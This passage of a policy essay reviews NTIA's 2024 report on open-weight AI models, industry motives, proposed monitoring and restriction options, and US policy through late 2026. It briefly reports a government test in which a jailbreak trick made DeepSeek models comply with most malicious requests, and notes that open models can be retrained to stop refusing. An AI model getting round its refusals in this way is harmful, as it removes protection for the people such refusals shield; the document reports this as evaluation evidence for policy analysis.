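There is stronger evidence that the other companies were not trying to burden their open competitors. OpenAI proposed a cost threshold that would have exempted almost all of OpenAI's open competitors. The licences Microsoft raised as a possibility would also have covered its own closed models. Microsoft and Google had both published weights of their own and opposed broad restrictions on open models. Organisations with no model to sell, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Johns Hopkins centre, also raised concerns.

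"Big Tech" is also a poor description of the critics of open models, because Meta, one of the largest technology companies, was the most prominent American publisher of open weights.

The charge also assumes that restrictions would have greatly benefited closed developers. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, NTIA doubted that open weights would substantially affect the market for advanced models, because few companies have the computing power to compete there, though it thought the markets for products built on those models might become more competitive. If NTIA was right, the leading closed developers had less to gain from restrictions than Andreessen Horowitz implied, though the Google memo suggests they may have believed otherwise.

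The argument about motives came back in July 2026, when more than 25 companies signed an open letter in defence of open weights. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed and treated this as competitive positioning, though not signing a letter is weak evidence of a company's motives. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

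The two sides also disagreed about large-scale distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model to improve a smaller one, and each side's position matches its business. Amodei wanted to prevent it, which would protect the money Anthropic spends on its own models. The letter in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but prefers targeted legal and commercial measures to sweeping restrictions on useful techniques.

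### Firms that gain from openness

Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest. In December 2023, it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Its *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. In the same document, the firm asks the government to provide shared benchmarks, evaluation tools and federal data so that newcomers can compete with rich incumbents. This may well be good policy, and it would also cut costs for companies the firm invests in.

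The firm later presented open model development as a contest with China. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* states that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study the firm conducted with OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch between models, and its traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, so the figure is a poor estimate of all AI use.

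Meta's interest was less direct. It told NTIA that open models set a "floor" for competition, preventing any company from controlling the basic technology and overcharging for it. That would benefit customers and also Meta, which did not sell access to its models at the time and had good reason to want rivals' models to become cheap. Meta also acknowledged that a developer's business model can affect whether it publishes weights. Its later turn towards closed models supports this, though Meta also gave security reasons for the change.

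Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Dell, another signatory of the July letter, sells servers. The August edition on Microsoft's website adds the cloud company Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. Intel had told NTIA in 2024 that open development was essential, according to the Open Source Initiative. All of these companies would probably gain customers if there were more open models. Uber also supported open weights, and it would benefit from cheaper models because it uses AI in its services.

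The companies had a financial interest in most of the evidence they gave, which is not enough reason to dismiss it. Their concessions against their own interests are more useful, because they had no commercial reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI's low rating of its own best models supports leaving the language models of 2024 alone. Hugging Face's concession about fake sexual images supports acting against abusive image models immediately, and Meta's concession about regaining control of weights supports testing more capable models before anyone publishes them.

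## What the report recommended and what was done

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, which left the developers' dispute over future models unsettled. The agency still had to advise the President, so it compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them.

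### Restriction, monitoring or openness

The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's report covers many restrictions the government could impose, including banning wide distribution of some weights, controlling their export, licensing the firms that receive them, and requiring developers to release models in stages. NTIA thought such restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people trying to make weapons and stop rival countries from building on American work.

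A prohibition on publishing weights would make it harder for outsiders to examine advanced models. It could also slow safety research, and investment and talent might move abroad, where developers could go on publishing. NTIA quoted Databricks, which said the biggest risks would come from a prohibition itself, and EleutherAI, which said that open weights let many more people work on safety than the few employed at large laboratories. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

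Under a monitoring policy, the government would keep testing open and closed models and hire people who could respond to the results. It could keep the benefits of open weights while learning which risks were real. But monitoring would cost public money and burden companies, especially small ones, and compulsory disclosure might expose trade secrets. NTIA warned that if officials did it badly, they could spend a lot without reducing the risks much.

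A policy of openness could mean leaving developers alone or helping them with subsidies and favourable purchasing rules. It would impose the lightest burden and, as Stability AI had argued, would reduce costs for small businesses. However, the government would learn less about the dangers, and subsidies might make them worse. NTIA quoted Google's warning that open models could accelerate deepfakes, disinformation and malicious services.

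NTIA chose monitoring, but it also wanted the government to support open models, for example through public computing for researchers, and to keep the power to restrict future classes of weights. One of its main reasons for choosing monitoring was that a ban would prevent the collection of evidence needed to judge whether the ban was justified. That is a good argument for models whose harms are limited, but evidence about a model that could help someone cause a pandemic has to come from somewhere other than its release. NTIA's answer was to study closed models first.

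### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations* begin with how the government should gather evidence. NTIA reasoned that the abilities of the best closed models are a good sign of what open models will be able to do later. It therefore recommended that the government encourage audits of certain closed models, and require them where it had the authority, above all for models ahead of the best open ones. It also recommended that the government decide which dual-use models should be tested before their weights are published, and make the results public as far as possible.

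Agencies would also keep a file on each risk, containing:

- one or more indicators, which could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate the outside world, or social, such as how many people use a system;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses if an indicator reached its threshold.

In the evaluation step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and track the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". They could use computing power as a first filter but would need better measures after that. NTIA gave the example of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks but was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model.

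The government would act only if the marginal risks "substantially" outweighed the marginal benefits. It could then forbid a model's release, or allow the public to use the model only on a company's servers. It could also require hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. NTIA suggested that export law or a new act of Congress might authorize these restrictions, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. It also listed measures that do not restrict weights, such as controls on dangerous materials and better filters against scam emails.

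NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It mentioned the US AI Safety Institute's testing plans, but it put no single agency in charge of the programme and set no budget or deadline. A later administration could therefore abandon most of the programme without repealing anything.

### The monitoring template

In an appendix, NTIA worked through one risk, that AI models would let more people make a weapon. Its two indicators were how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. Testers would first try to get the best open and closed models to help, and specialists would judge how useful the help was.

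The answers determine which of three measures an agency should consider. The first is to restrict both open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. The second is to restrict physical ingredients or equipment. The third is to place security controls on customers who use sensitive data, such as biological data, to fine-tune closed models through an API.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
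|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
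| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

If a model lets someone with a master's degree make a weapon from ingredients that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the agency should consider restricting either the weights or the ingredients. If the law already controls the ingredients tightly and the model can guide an average person, the only measure left in the grid is to restrict access to models.

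The grid includes no suggestion to restrict weights because of how much a model helps people with doctorates. This fits the risk NTIA chose, which is that more people could become able to make a weapon. NTIA noted that scientists' use of AI to create more potent weapons is a separate risk that would need its own indicators.

The template's weakness is that nobody can safely run the decisive test, which would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Testers have to rely on substitutes such as the written tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, and the template does not specify how strong that indirect evidence must be. NTIA presented the template as an example of how officials might decide and left the actual thresholds to specialists.

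### Who got what they asked for

Of the developers, GitHub took the position closest to the policy NTIA adopted. GitHub wanted evidence of marginal risk before any restriction, and NTIA based its policy on that principle. NTIA added that the evidence could come from closed models, so officials would not have to wait for an open model to cause harm.

Meta got its main request, no new limits on existing models, as well as NTIA's support for government testing methods. But Meta had argued that it was too early to require particular tests, and NTIA wanted officials to be able to compel audits. A passage quoted by FedScoop applies this power to dual-use models in general, open or closed. The detailed recommendation emphasizes closed models most, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have faced more audits than Meta. Meta would have been more exposed to the proposed tests before open release.

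NTIA did not give Databricks the assurance it wanted that open weights would be allowed even at the frontier. It also did not adopt Google's presumption against publishing the most capable models, and instead put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a restriction. It included Microsoft's idea of licences for models with weapons-related abilities as one of the later options. In the template, each agency would handle the dangers it understood, much as Microsoft had suggested.

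OpenAI had proposed using development cost to decide which models need testing, but NTIA thought that any single numerical measure would become outdated. Like OpenAI, it was interested in making the systems that a model might be used to attack more resilient. Stability AI and others wanted duties to fall on deployers. NTIA was sympathetic in general terms, saying that the most effective measures will often apply after a model's release, but it made no proposal on liability.

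Hugging Face could welcome the report's support for public computing and research, but the possible duty on hosting sites would have reduced its discretion over what to remove. IBM's influence is easier to trace, because NTIA's footnotes cite the company on the need for agencies to share expertise and for international cooperation.

### Reactions in July and August 2024

In NTIA's (2024) press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the report showed the way to American leadership "by embracing openness". The accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) had a more accurate headline, about monitoring without mandatory restrictions.

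Supporters of open models concentrated on the first message. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* quotes Darío Gil, then IBM's research director, who was pleased and hoped the report would speed up investment in open-source AI. He did not comment on the monitoring programme. Nextgov also reported that NTIA had found that weights "should be publicly available", a stronger claim than NTIA made. The Decoder's headline, *US government opts against regulating open source AI models for now*, included the qualification "for now".

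In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi, policy director of the think tank's Open Technology Institute, praised the report's focus on marginal risk and its call for rigorous evidence.

The government took one step that was in line with NTIA's recommendations. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. These agreements could have given officials the early warning NTIA wanted, but they were voluntary and did not cover Meta.

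### Promotion under Trump

The government never set up most of the programme. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirements that would have supplied some of the evidence. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. In May, the new administration announced that it would withdraw those controls.

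In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was still responsible for testing models, but its focus shifted towards competitiveness and foreign threats.

The administration set out its view of open weights in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers but called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It gave NTIA, which had recommended monitoring a year earlier, the job of bringing companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Trump had moved federal policy towards the third of NTIA's options while keeping some testing, which CAISI was to carry out on both American and Chinese systems.

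CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and compared them with American models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

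These results are useful to a company choosing a customer service model, but the refusal scores are weak evidence about marginal risk because users can train an open model to stop refusing.

### Federal policy in 2026

Trump returned to testing in June 2026, after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. He ordered a programme that let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

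The 2026 framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that officials told American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports the same exemption for American ones. NTIA had wanted to test closed models as an early warning and some open models before release. The framework covers closed models only if their developers agree.

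Some officials had considered restrictions on open weights, but industry leaders objected, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The exemption was a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had asked for mandatory reviews.

The government has started to limit who may use weights, rather than who may publish them. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' tools built on them. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the order became public on 19 October. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the department was worried partly because DeepSeek stores data on Chinese servers. That is a strong reason to ban DeepSeek's own app but a weak one to ban running its weights on an agency's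 own machines, because the data can stay there. The department's other concern, that the models might contain malware or security flaws, applies to both.

Two House committees want to go further. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. They add that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can rename it and build it into other products.

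The committees want a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A similar bill that Congress advanced in September would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

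These are recommendations and bills, and control of Congress is about to change because Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Her draft would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would revive compulsory audits, though for a different danger from those NTIA had in mind.

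Any licensing rule for weights would also raise the constitutional question of whether weights are speech, which NTIA left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that the answer is still unclear, but that Congress should build First Amendment protections into a licensing system.

### How to measure the lag

NTIA thought restrictions would work best before a dangerous ability appeared in an open-weight model. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a researcher picks a test, finds the best score by an open-weight model, and looks up when a closed model first scored as high. The lag is the time between the two releases. For example, if Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 in July 2024, the lag was then 16 months.

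Several choices can change the answer:

- **Unmatched models.** A researcher who counts only closed models that open ones have already caught will make the lag look too short. Stability AI made this mistake in 2024 when it left out GPT-4.
- **The start date.** A company may have a model for months before announcing it, so the lag since release is shorter than the time since the ability first existed.
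- **The test.** If both kinds of model score close to 100%, the lag appears to vanish even when one is much better at harder work. Developers can also train a model to do well on a popular test.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the British estimate and notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

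The institute's estimate is more useful for deciding about hacking tools, because a model can lag by different amounts in different skills. Neither figure applies directly to biological weapons.

The House chairmen claim that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Five months is within the British range, so the finding supports a short lag but does not show that the lag has collapsed. It is still worrying, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and anyone can now download a model that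 may be nearly as good at this task.

### Whether the government can wait

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January and testers need six weeks to establish that it has a dangerous ability. With a four-month lag, an open-weight model will have the same ability by 1 May, which leaves the government about 11 weeks to respond. With a seven-month lag, the government has about 24 weeks. The 30 days of early access in Trump's framework would add roughly four weeks, if the developer takes part.

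Federal agencies have rarely acted on AI within the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Biden gave NTIA 270 days just to consult and report, and the order against DeepSeek came 18 months after the company became famous. The average lag also overstates how much time agencies can count on, since open-weight models will sometimes catch up sooner.

A policy of waiting can work only if officials decide in advance which test results will trigger a response and what that response will be. NTIA's risk files were meant to set this out, so the failure to build them matters more at four months than it did at 16.

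Even a prepared government would have limited power over foreign weights. A ban on publication would apply to Meta but not to Zhipu, and NTIA had warned that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting them too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting sites are an obvious candidate. GitHub told NTIA that most files posted online remain obscure until a platform helps people find them, so removing a model from the main sites would reduce its use, though it would not stop a determined attacker.

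The lag is more useful for defence. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their systems, much as OpenAI had proposed to NTIA in 2024, but not every organisation will be a partner. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open weights for serious attacks, but it does not establish marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

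China may lengthen the lag between open-weight and closed models. In October 2026, its government proposed export controls on its most advanced AI technology. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the criteria include training with 10^26 operations, the threshold for Biden's reporting requirement, as well as two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models. Customers abroad could still use Chinese models through an API. The consultation on the proposal closed on 15 November, and the rules are not final. If they keep the strongest Chinese weights in China, the lag will grow unless American developers publish the weights of more of their own best models.
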